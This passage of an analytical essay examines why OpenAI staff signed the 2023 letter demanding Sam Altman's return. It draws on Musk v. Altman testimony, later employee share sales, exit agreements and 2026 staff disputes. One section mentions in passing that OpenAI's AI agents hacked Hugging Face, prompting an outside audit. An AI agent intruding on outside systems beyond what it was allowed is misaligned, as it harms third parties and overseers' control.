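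Microsoft's interests were somewhat different. Nadella said publicly that he would work with Altman wherever Altman went. But if Altman returned to OpenAI, Microsoft wanted the existing directors to resign and OpenAI's governance to change so that nothing similar could happen again.

On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Smith by text message. Nadella replied "No" to one name, and Scott replied "strong strong no" to another. Smith called it "too risky" to let Lawrence Summers decide Altman's future, but Altman said he would accept Summers because he wanted to save the company.

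This was considerable influence for a company without a board seat, but it had limits. According to The American Bazaar, Nadella testified that OpenAI initially chose none of the 13 or 14 candidates Microsoft suggested, and that Microsoft could not have done anything if OpenAI had ignored its views. Microsoft seems to have had more success blocking candidates than getting its own appointed.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

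Five explanations for the letter are common: money, fear that OpenAI would collapse, loyalty to Altman, concern for the mission, and peer pressure. An event helps distinguish between them only if these motives would have led people to behave differently.

Brockman and three senior researchers resigned on Friday night, within hours of the firing and before the press had reported any danger to the sale. Leaving could have cost them a lot of money, because former employees faced lower limits on how much equity they could sell. Loyalty or anger explains their behaviour better than the tender offer does. But they were unusually employable, and four resignations are weak evidence about the motives of the other 770 employees.

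The events of Sunday night led to the letter, but they are far less helpful for telling the motives apart. When the directors appointed Shear, they ruled out Altman's return, put the share sale back in danger, made a collapse more likely and overruled Murati. Within hours, Microsoft had also given the staff somewhere else to work. An employee with any of the five motives had more reason to sign on Monday morning than on Saturday night.

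Shear's first promises were to hire an independent investigator to look into the firing and to reform the leadership team, both within 30 days. Employees who worried mainly about whether Altman had misled the board, or whether OpenAI was being careful enough, had a reason to wait for the investigation, but hardly anyone did. This counts against the idea that a wish for more caution drove the letter. It is still compatible with a belief that the mission required keeping OpenAI's staff together, which is closer to the letter's argument.

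Sutskever's change of mind is harder to interpret. He voted to fire Altman on Friday although he held vested equity worth billions of dollars, so money did not decide that vote. By Monday he had signed the letter. He testified in 2026 that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The risk of collapse had grown since Friday, which also put his fortune at greater risk. The timing therefore does not separate concern for the company from concern for money, for him or for anyone else with a large stake.

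Most employees signed on Monday, a day before Scott's post publicly promised that Microsoft would match their pay. If most had waited for that promise, it would have been strong evidence of a financial motive. Some may have cared more about other things than pay, while others may have expected the board to give in before they had to leave.

The settlement on Tuesday night is consistent with every explanation except perhaps the letter's complaint about the board. The letter had demanded that all the directors resign, but Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman, kept his seat, and Hurd did not get a seat. The staff stayed anyway, so they evidently cared more about getting Altman and Brockman back than about removing every director. But Altman's return was also Thrive's condition for buying their shares.

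Thrive linked its purchase of employees' units to Altman's return within hours of the firing, so employees never had to choose between him and the money. If Thrive had promised on Saturday to buy the units at the agreed price regardless of who ran OpenAI, the signatures on Monday would be much better evidence of what the staff wanted.

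## What participants have said about their motives

More than 740 people signed the employee letter, but only a few have publicly explained why. Most of the good evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the charity he had helped to fund. Witnesses testified under oath and faced questions from opposing lawyers, so their accounts deserve more weight than interviews, and much more than anonymous remarks to reporters. The signatories among them mostly said they feared OpenAI would collapse. None of them seems to have given the tender offer as a reason.

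### The lawsuit and its verdict

Musk sued in 2024. By the time of the trial, he was accusing OpenAI of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and Microsoft of helping. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* put his demand at $150 billion. Lawyers took depositions (sworn interviews before trial) from the main participants in 2025. The trial lasted about three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

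Altman's firing was a side issue in the case. Musk's lawyers used it to argue that Altman was dishonest and that Microsoft had taken control of the charity. OpenAI's lawyers used it to show that the directors had acted hastily. Neither side needed to prove why employees signed the letter, so the lawyers asked about it only in passing.

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. Fortune (2026) had reported at the start of the trial that the jury's verdict on liability would be only advisory. The verdict does not settle what happened in November 2023, because the jurors did not have to decide whether Altman had misled the board, which witnesses were telling the truth, or what the employees wanted.

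Several witnesses had a financial interest in OpenAI when they testified. Josh Achiam, the company's "chief futurist", owned millions of dollars of its shares and had already sold more than $10 million worth, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Musk's lawyers asked to treat Ilya Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake. The judge refused but gave both sides extra leeway in questioning him, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

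### Campbell's fear of Microsoft

Rosie Campbell worked on policy research at OpenAI and later on a team that studied the risks of AGI. She testified that she signed the employees' letter because she feared the company would disintegrate and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought was less committed to safety.

This is a strange reason to sign a letter that threatened to take everyone to Microsoft. It makes sense if she expected the board to give in, because then the move would not happen. Her account also shows that an employee could sign because of the mission without much enthusiasm for Altman. But the settlement did not give her what she wanted. She told the court she was concerned because the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones, according to Piedmont Exedra.

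Campbell is a fairly credible witness on this point. Musk's lawyers called her, and she had left OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it was dissolving her team. Fortune (2025) lists her among 12 former employees who asked the court to hear their concerns about the company. She had no obvious reason to make the letter look good, though a critic of OpenAI who had signed it might well want a principled explanation for doing so.

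Her testimony is more useful for understanding the letter than that of most of the famous witnesses, because nearly all the signatories were ordinary employees like her. Her relevance to the lawsuit was less clear, because she was not an executive and had seen none of the decisions that affected Musk's donations. Field and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for The Verge, wondered why she was there. OpenAI's lawyer asked her whether she had any idea how she had ended up in the courtroom, but withdrew the question after an objection.

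### Sutskever's change of sides

Sutskever voted to fire Altman and later signed the letter to bring him back. In his deposition on 1 October 2025, he said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". At the independent directors' request, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it to them as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the board's discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

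Sutskever badly misjudged how employees would react to Altman's firing. The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who published a book about Altman in 2025, wrote that their reaction astounded him because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever disputed this under oath, saying he had not expected them "to feel strongly either way", according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. If he thought about the tender offer beforehand, he evidently did not expect it to turn them against the board.

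#### Why he signed

Ilya Sutskever said in a deposition that he withdrew his support for the firing "because I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed" (excerpted in Heath, *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, 2026). He gave the same reason at the trial seven months later, saying he had signed the letter to try to save the company (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026).

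Much of this fear came from OpenAI's executives, who met the directors after the firing and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent, and Sutskever recalled that she said so even more bluntly. He testified that he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

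The directors also discussed a merger in which the leaders of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and said the other directors were much more supportive. Asked why he objected, he said, "I just didn't want to." Toner testified that she thought the merger was worth considering among a set of difficult options. The talks were very brief, but they may have given Sutskever a second reason to want Altman back, since one alternative was a takeover by a competitor.

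Ilya Sutskever also came under personal pressure. Greg Brockman's wife, Anna, reportedly pleaded with him at the office to reconsider. Sutskever had officiated at the couple's wedding in 2019.

Reporters disagree about what he was referring to in two of the phrases he used at the trial. Piedmont Exedra says he called the reversal "a Hail Mary" (a desperate last attempt). ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* connects both this phrase and "I didn't want it to be destroyed" with his original decision to remove Altman. The deposition is clearer than either quotation, so it is better evidence of why he changed sides.

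#### His stake

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever in the deposition whether, on the Saturday after the firing, he had been worried about losing his equity. "I was not concerned," he answered. Molo then asked what the equity had been worth, and Sutskever's lawyer told him not to give a number. A little later, Molo began to ask whether Sutskever had been concerned at some other time about losing it, but withdrew the question. Sutskever signed the letter on Monday, and he never said under questioning whether he was worried about his equity by then.

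The denial is somewhat believable, because he had already put a $4 billion holding at risk by voting to fire Altman. However, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His denial is also weak evidence about everyone else's motives, because losing half of $1 million might change how a person lives in a way that losing half of $4 billion would not.

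By the time of the trial his stake was worth about $7 billion, which is surprisingly low. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to $852 billion, so his 2023 holding would have grown to around $40 billion if he had kept all of it and the company had issued no new shares. He may have sold much of it, later share issues certainly diluted his stake, and the 2023 and trial figures may not count the same units. The trial figure is also far below Celebrity Net Worth's estimate of his wealth, which is about $30 billion.

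### Murati's two roles

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, supplied much of the evidence against Altman and then was the first to sign the letter demanding his return. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. He did not check her claims with the other people involved because, he said, he "fully believed" her.

Murati stood by her criticisms in her deposition, which the court played in May 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another the complete opposite. When a lawyer asked whether she had found him candid and truthful by the autumn of 2023, she replied, "Not always," according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. She called her concerns "completely management related" and said that the problems continued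 after he came back.

She nevertheless wanted him back, because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the directors had not followed a process that anyone could trust. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report both reasons in their notes on the trial. These reasons are compatible with her complaints, since an executive can think that her boss is chaotic and sometimes dishonest and still think that firing him without an explanation will wreck the company.

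Murati's text messages from the time are probably better evidence than her testimony, because she wrote them before anyone had sued. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes the 78 messages she and Altman exchanged in 14 hours between Sunday evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Directionally very bad." Elsewhere in the exchange he asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. She said it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in charge of AGI.

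Altman therefore knew about the letter before the board received it, and he was discussing with its first signatory when to send it. This makes the letter look less like a spontaneous revolt and more like part of a campaign that he and Murati were running together, though it does not mean that he wrote it or that the employees were insincere.

Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott of Microsoft that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed "our petition". Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support. She wrote that it was very important not to lose researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. In all these messages she is trying to keep the staff together. The messages do not mention the share sale, but the lawyers chose which ones to exhibit, and she had little reason to raise the sale with Microsoft.

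Murati almost certainly had a financial interest. Altman testified that he was the only person on the executive team without OpenAI equity. If that was true in November 2023, every other executive who warned the directors that OpenAI could be destroyed also stood to lose money if it was.

Toner blames Murati for much of what went wrong. She testified that Murati was "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the firing. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an obvious interest in sharing the blame for a failed decision. Still, some employees might have waited for an explanation before signing their letter if they had known that Murati, its first signatory, was a main source of the case against Altman.

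### Altman, Brockman and Nadella

Altman's testimony, as recorded by Lopatto and Field, was mostly about his own reasons for returning. He said he had been angry and was tempted to do pure research at Microsoft, where he could have "made a ton of money" and had an easier life. But he said he "cared about the mission and the people" and felt he was watching years of work "be destroyed". His claim to have passed up money is plausible, since he had almost no OpenAI equity and Microsoft would have paid him well. However, it is not evidence of the motives of colleagues who had a lot of equity and could keep it only if OpenAI survived.

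Brockman spoke more openly about money, but only because Musk's lawyers had his diary. Years before the crisis, when OpenAI was considering a for-profit company, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to 1 billion?" In his deposition he said that the mission was his primary consideration and money was secondary. When pressed on how important money was, he said that it "definitely mattered". The diary and testimony show that an early leader of OpenAI could have both motives, and that people were unlikely to say so unless confronted with their private writing. They are not evidence of why he resigned in November 2023, within hours of Altman's firing. No comparable diary from a signatory has become public.

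Nadella blamed the board, testifying that he never got a clear explanation of the firing, suspected jealousy or miscommunication, and thought the whole affair was "amateur city". He said that at first he saw "a bunch of people leaving" and offered them jobs to keep "the band" together. Luciano-Adams quotes him as saying he also wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", which fits poorly with his offer to hire all of them.

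He said more about what the employees were going to do than about why. But the $25 billion estimate suggests that Microsoft did not expect several hundred people to follow Altman out of loyalty alone.

### What the directors say staff heard and feared

Toner has explained the letter more fully than anyone else who opposed it, and she is one of the few named participants to mention the tender offer. She said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that people inside the company heard there were only two possibilities: Altman would return immediately with a new board and no accountability, or OpenAI would be destroyed. She said she understood why that led many of them to support Altman's return. Some, she said, were about to make a lot of money from the tender offer, and others loved their team, wanted to keep their job or cared about the work.

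In Toner's account, money was one of several motives, all of which depended on the belief that OpenAI was about to collapse. She did not say how many people were thinking of the share sale, and she was in a poor position to know because the staff wanted her removed from the board.

Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that a lawyer for OpenAI had warned her that the firing might bring the company down, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties (her legal obligations as a director) if she did not resign at once. Fortune (2023) reported that she rejected this argument because the board's duty was to the mission. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, reports that Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said they would all quit otherwise.

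Tasha McCauley testified that she and the other directors had heard reports of phone calls in which Altman and Brockman told employees, "There's been an evil coup." McCauley was not on the calls herself. If the reports were accurate, some employees got their first explanation of the firing from the two men it had hurt most, while the directors were refusing to give details. McCauley also testified about profit incentives, but the published accounts do not say that she connected them with the employees' signatures.

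The witnesses disagree about how likely OpenAI was to fall apart without Altman. Murati and Sutskever thought it would, and Campbell feared it would. Toner said that employees had more than two options, and the settlement supports her to some extent, because Altman came back without a board seat, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and a law firm investigated. But she has also said that near the end the board had to choose between undoing the firing and letting the company fall apart. Both views may be right about different days, since the other options were more realistic on Saturday, before almost all employees had threatened to leave.

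The employees also created part of the danger themselves. OpenAI would collapse if enough people left because they expected it to collapse, so each threat to resign gave the next person more reason to make one. Someone who signed on Monday afternoon could have sincerely wanted to save the company and still have added to the danger.

A collapse would have ended OpenAI's research, broken up its teams, and made its equity worthless. A devoted employee and one worried about losing a few million dollars would therefore both truthfully say, "I thought OpenAI would be destroyed." The witnesses' agreement that they feared a collapse is weaker evidence about their motives than it first appears.

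#### Fear of retaliation

Toner said on the same podcast that many employees were afraid to oppose Altman. Some had seen him retaliate against critics or had experienced it themselves, she said, and they expected him to make their lives miserable if they spoke out and he then returned. Such fear would help explain why so few people refused to sign, since signatures were visible to colleagues and by Monday his return looked quite likely.

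Some evidence from before the crisis supports this. Sutskever's memo had a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", and he sent it as a disappearing email, which shows that even a co-founder and director was nervous about leaks. But the retaliation section rested on what Murati told him, and he admitted that he had not spoken to the human resources executive who was present at the meetings it described. He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". No ordinary employee seems to have testified that they signed out of fear.

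### Pressure from colleagues, and the sale itself

The bluntest accounts come from anonymous current and former employees, who told Business Insider in December 2023 that the longtime staff behind the letter had started phoning colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign. This fits with reports of calls and messages imploring hesitant colleagues to sign. Long service brought both larger stakes and closer ties, so the callers may have been protecting their equity, but they may equally have been the people who had worked with Altman longest and cared most about the company.

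This kind of pressure makes a signature weaker evidence of any motive other than a wish not to stand apart. It also weakens the inference from the 97 percent figure, since the hundreds of people who signed may not have decided independently. Nobody knows how many received a call or how many would have signed anyway.

The same Business Insider article has the most direct testimony about the tender offer. One employee said that without Altman the sale would have been cancelled and the equity would have been worth nothing. A former employee guessed that about 70 percent of the people who signed were hoping that the sale would go through. These remarks are valuable because the speakers had no jury to persuade and, being anonymous, could admit to something embarrassing. However, the remarks can't be checked, and the 70 percent figure wasn't based on a count.

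Few people would want to say under their own names that they had helped to overturn a charity's decision so that they could sell shares, and those who still held equity had reason not to embarrass the company. Critics had an even stronger reason to stay silent. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who left in 2023 before the crisis, wrote that he signed a non-disparagement agreement (a promise not to criticise OpenAI) only to avoid losing his vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he gave up his equity to avoid such an agreement. Fortune (2024) reported both statements. Equity therefore affected what some former employees said about OpenAI, though it is hard to prove that it affected anyone's decision to sign the employee letter calling for Altman's return.

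A financial stake in OpenAI did not reliably predict what a person would do. Sutskever had a stake and still voted to fire Altman. Todor Markov, another of the former employees in the 2025 filing, told Fortune that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot if Musk won, but he joined the filing anyway.

The people who have spoken are also unrepresentative of the staff. Most were executives, founders or critics, while the typical signatory was an engineer or researcher who had been at OpenAI for a year or two at most and has never been asked about signing under oath. The two dozen or so employees who did not sign have said even less. Some may have disagreed with the letter, and others may have been on holiday. A few candid interviews with non-signatories who had large vested holdings would be especially informative, because they chose not to sign despite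 having the same financial reason to do so as their colleagues.

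## How the same workforce acted as its stakes grew

In November 2023, Altman's return suited both employees' principles and their financial interests, which makes it hard to tell why they signed the letter. In some later disputes at OpenAI, the two conflicted, and by then far more money was at stake. The company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $852 billion in under three years.

Staff have opposed their leaders more openly since the largest share sales, but no later protest has drawn anything like the 97 percent who signed the 2023 letter. Neither of two plausible predictions fits this record well. If money governs what staff will do together, they should have become keener to protect the share price as they grew richer. Alternatively, those who cashed out should have dissented more, since someone who has already made $10 million can more easily risk losing their job.

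### The later share sales

| Sale | Valuation | Amount | Buyer | Sellers | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | SoftBank | About 400 eligible | $10 million |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Thrive, SoftBank and others | More than 600 | $30 million |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | OpenAI | Not public | Not public |

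Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees*, reported that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, offered $210 a share in December 2024. OpenAI put the stock eligible for sale at $2 billion, and up to $400 million of it might not have found a buyer. The company had more than 2,000 employees by then, and fewer than one in five could sell anything.

The October 2025 sale was much bigger. OpenAI had tripled the limit per person to $30 million at investors' request, and about 75 people sold the full amount, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, citing the Wall Street Journal. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each.

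This was probably also the first chance to sell for many who had signed the employee letter as new recruits. Under the two-year rule, someone who joined in the summer of 2023 would have missed the SoftBank sale and waited almost two years after signing for any cash. If the prospect of a payout influenced these recruits in November 2023, that payout was still far off.

OpenAI was willing to let staff sell more than $10 billion of stock in October 2025, and they sold about two thirds of that. A person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that this could show confidence in the business (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*). Employees who kept stock still had a reason to care about its price. Many of them must still have had a lot of equity, so "cashed out" describes these employees only loosely.

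In the August 2026 sale, OpenAI itself bought the stock from current and former employees, without outside investors, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Bloomberg first reported the size of the purchase and CNBC confirmed the sale, as 李 noted in *IPO前再套现*. In 2023 Thrive could hold back the employees' money until Altman returned. When OpenAI is the buyer, its own management decides whether and when staff get paid. There is no public evidence that managers have used this power against critics, but a cautious employee might well consider the possibility.

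By June 2026, OpenAI employees had received more than $9 billion from at least eight share sales in five years, according to The Information's figures cited in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). The sales of 2023, 2024 and 2025 add up to about that much, so employees received almost all the money after the employee letter. The August purchase brought the total to around $16 billion.

These sales make sellers less dependent on OpenAI, but could also give them a reason to stay. Companies hold such sales largely to keep people from leaving, and Ghaffary mentions Meta's nine-figure offers to researchers as one reason OpenAI might want to hold them. An employee who has sold once may stay, and stay on good terms, to be able to sell again. Employees also have more money at stake, since a holding worth $1 million at the 2023 price would be worth $9.9 million at a valuation of $852 billion, before any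 dilution from new shares.

### The exit agreements

The clearest case of OpenAI using equity to influence what people said came to light in May 2024, when Vox reported that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or admit that the agreement existed. If they refused, they risked losing their vested equity or being shut out of future tender offers, which would have been nearly as bad.

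Altman responded publicly that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published the company documents containing it, which he had signed. His signature shows that the terms had reached the top of the company, but it doesn't prove that he was lying, because executives do sign long documents without reading every clause.

OpenAI backed down within days. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers, and released most people who had already signed such a clause. The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

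A threat can work without being carried out, as the employee letter had shown, so the company's defence that it had never cancelled anyone's equity is weak evidence that the threat had no effect. How leavers acted while the threat stood is better evidence. Jacob Hilton signed to protect his equity, while Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and expected to lose his. Most leavers seem to have acted more like Hilton, because the terms stayed out of the press for years even though every departing employee who received the papers could have leaked them.

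This does not directly explain how staff acted in November 2023, when many did not know the clause existed. The clause also pressured employees only to stay silent. An employee might keep quiet about OpenAI's faults to protect $3 million and still refuse to sign a letter praising its chief executive. Even so, the episode makes it harder to believe that equity of this size had no effect on anyone's conduct.

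OpenAI reversed its restrictions on share sales less completely than its restrictions on speech. Despite its promise of equal treatment, the rules of the SoftBank sale guaranteed former employees only $2 million in sales if there were too many sellers, while current employees could still sell up to $10 million. OpenAI did stop penalising people who had gone to competitors. Goldman points out that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left in 2021 to found Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria for selling any OpenAI shares they owned.

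### The former employees' filing

In April 2025, twelve former employees asked the court in *Musk v. Altman* to accept a brief supporting Musk on one central question. OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that would have ended the charity's control of the business. The twelve argued that this control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them.

Several of them stood to lose money if their side won, including Todor Markov, who had much of his savings in OpenAI equity. He had no obvious selfish financial motive for joining, though his risk was limited. A brief from outsiders rarely decides a case, so joining added only a small chance of a large loss. He had also moved to a good job at Anthropic, a competitor, which would make such a loss easier to bear.

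Rosie Campbell is the most useful person on the list for understanding the 2023 letter because she had signed that too, by her own account to keep OpenAI from falling apart. In 2025 she opposed a restructuring that investors wanted. Concern for the mission would explain both decisions, while a simple wish to protect the share price would explain only the first. But she is only one person, and unusually principled signatories are more likely than others to appear in a later court filing.

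Hilton and Kokotajlo also joined the filing. Hilton's case suggests how much the exit agreements had mattered. He was arguing against OpenAI in court less than a year after it began releasing people from their promises of silence. His opinion of the company may not have changed much in that time, but he had less to lose by speaking.

None of the twelve still worked at OpenAI. Their filing is good evidence that people with equity in the company can act in ways that could lower its value, but it is little evidence of what they would have done with a manager, a team and unvested stock to lose.

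### Staff against Brockman's political spending

Current employees challenged a leader more directly in 2026. Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political network that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. By the end of June they had each paid $12.5 million. At a meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the company's relationship with the network. OpenAI later said that Brockman had given the money in a personal capacity and that the company did not control the group.

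Some researchers then gave their own money to the other side. Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported that seven current employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a rival group that supports tighter safety rules. One research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this, and another $200,000 to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who had co-written a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million to defeat Bores, who narrowly lost. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups supporting him.

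Strict regulation could well reduce OpenAI's profits, so these donors were probably acting against their financial interest, though it is unclear how strongly. Rules that burden every large developer might do OpenAI little harm relative to its competitors, and some employees may have thought Brockman's spending was itself bad for business. The size of Cerón Uribe's donations fits the idea that wealth frees people to act against their financial interest, because few engineers on an ordinary salary could give away $400,000. But there is no public record of whether he had sold any equity, and the other three donors named by Fearn gave $5,000 each, which people can do without being wealthy.

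At the end of September, the New York Times reported that Brockman would not pay the rest of his pledge. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) attributed this to an intense backlash, while *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal messages and attributed it to staff. Pressure from staff very likely mattered, but its effect is difficult to separate from that of the public criticism Brockman faced at the same time.

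The retreat shows that OpenAI's staff could still influence a leader in 2026, even for a cause from which they did not stand to profit. Brockman fits the more cynical prediction better. He told the court his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, and he was funding opposition to rules that might have reduced their value. He may sincerely believe those rules would be bad for everyone, and Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation. His $25 million was also less than 0.1% of his stake.

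That summer, a larger group of employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Of its 1,171 signatories from AI companies, 394 worked at OpenAI, which had confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing the month before. Slower AI progress could hurt a company whose valuation depends on fast growth.

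The signatories ran little risk, however. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed too, so employees had little reason to fear their managers' reaction. The statement called for the means to slow all the leading companies together, so a slowdown would not leave OpenAI behind its competitors. Even so, the 394 signatories were less than a fifth of the staff, assuming OpenAI had at least as many employees as in late 2024. In 2023, about two thirds of the workforce had signed the employee letter overnight.

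### The dismissal of three safety researchers

The closest later parallel to Altman's firing came in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI abruptly dismissed three safety staff and gave the public only a brief explanation. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. The third person dismissed, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

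OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It defended the decision as a response to a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

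On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, said that the company's handling of their dismissal had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". It ended with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which hundreds of employees had posted online in November 2023 in support of Altman. Wang went further, urging employees on social media to "take a stand now".

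Employees do not seem to have protested the dismissals together or in public. No joint letter, walkout or threat to resign appears to have come to light. Individual employees argued about the case, and some may have protested internally.

Staff revolted when Altman's firing endangered everyone's equity, but did not when the three researchers were fired, which endangered nobody else's equity. This fits the financial explanation, and a public revolt shortly before a stock market listing might even have cost staff money. The contrast is suggestive, but the two events also differed in other ways. Few employees are likely to have known the researchers as well as they knew Altman. When the researchers were fired, the company's survival was not in question, and no other company was offering all the staff jobs, as Microsoft had in 2023. Many staff may also have believed OpenAI's accusation, which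 was more specific than the one the board made in 2023.

Fear may also have kept employees silent, even wealthy ones who sympathized with the three researchers. What happened to the researchers gave their colleagues reason to be afraid, and the law would have offered limited protection. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California protects employees who report concerns to the government or within their company, but not those who go to private outside groups or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that the researchers probably wouldn't qualify as protected whistleblowers.

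### Who left and who arrived

OpenAI's staff changed over time, but all these comparisons treat it as one group. The company had 770 employees when the letter came out and more than 2,000 a year later. Even if nobody had left, fewer than 39 percent of the staff in December 2024 could have been there for the crisis. The share must have been smaller by 2026, because many people left.

Some of the people most willing to criticise the company left. Ilya Sutskever, the only director who had signed the letter, left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, left the same month and said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, also announced her departure that month and complained about how OpenAI treated its teams, as Fortune (2024) reported. She later joined the former employees' filing. Mira Murati, the letter's first signatory,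 left in September, along with the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a research vice president, Barret Zoph. Fortune (2024) described Altman as scrambling to explain the September departures.

When critics leave, the remaining staff look more contented, even if nobody has changed their mind. Such departures would make OpenAI's workforce seem more protective of the company as the share price rose, without money having influenced anyone who stayed. New hires could have had the same effect, since anyone who joined in 2025 had read about the firing, the exit agreements and the safety departures and had chosen to come anyway.

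Dissent could also increase because of whom OpenAI hires. Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Both had established careers in safety and could expect to find other work. Wang had also been back for less than two years. Under the rule in earlier sales, she probably could not have sold any stock granted since her return, so her speaking out is not evidence that selling stock makes people braver.

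Wealth also affects who stays. More senior executives, including the chief operating officer and Altman's top deputy, left in the summer of 2026, although a stock market listing was on the way. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributed these changes mostly to strategy, so the executives may not have chosen to leave. But since 2024 departing employees have been able to keep their vested equity without promising not to criticize the company, and someone with millions of dollars can afford to go. An employee who sold $30 million of stock in October 2025, resigned and then attacked the company would be an example of money freeing someone to dissent, but would not appear in a count of dissenting staff.

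## What other companies and studies of employee ownership show

In 2014, employees of Market Basket, a supermarket chain in New England, forced its board to take back its chief executive even though they owned no part of the company. A revolt like the one at OpenAI therefore doesn't require equity, although equity may still have motivated OpenAI's staff.

### Market Basket in 2014

Market Basket had 71 stores, 25,000 non-union employees and revenue of $4.6 billion. Its only shareholders were nine members of the Demoulas family, according to the business school case study *We Are Market Basket* (Ton, Kochan and Reavis, 2015). Two branches of the family had been fighting in court since 1990. Arthur T. Demoulas, chief executive since 2008, controlled the board only because a relative from the other branch voted with him. She changed sides, and on 23 June 2014 a board controlled by his cousin,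 Arthur S. Demoulas, fired him.

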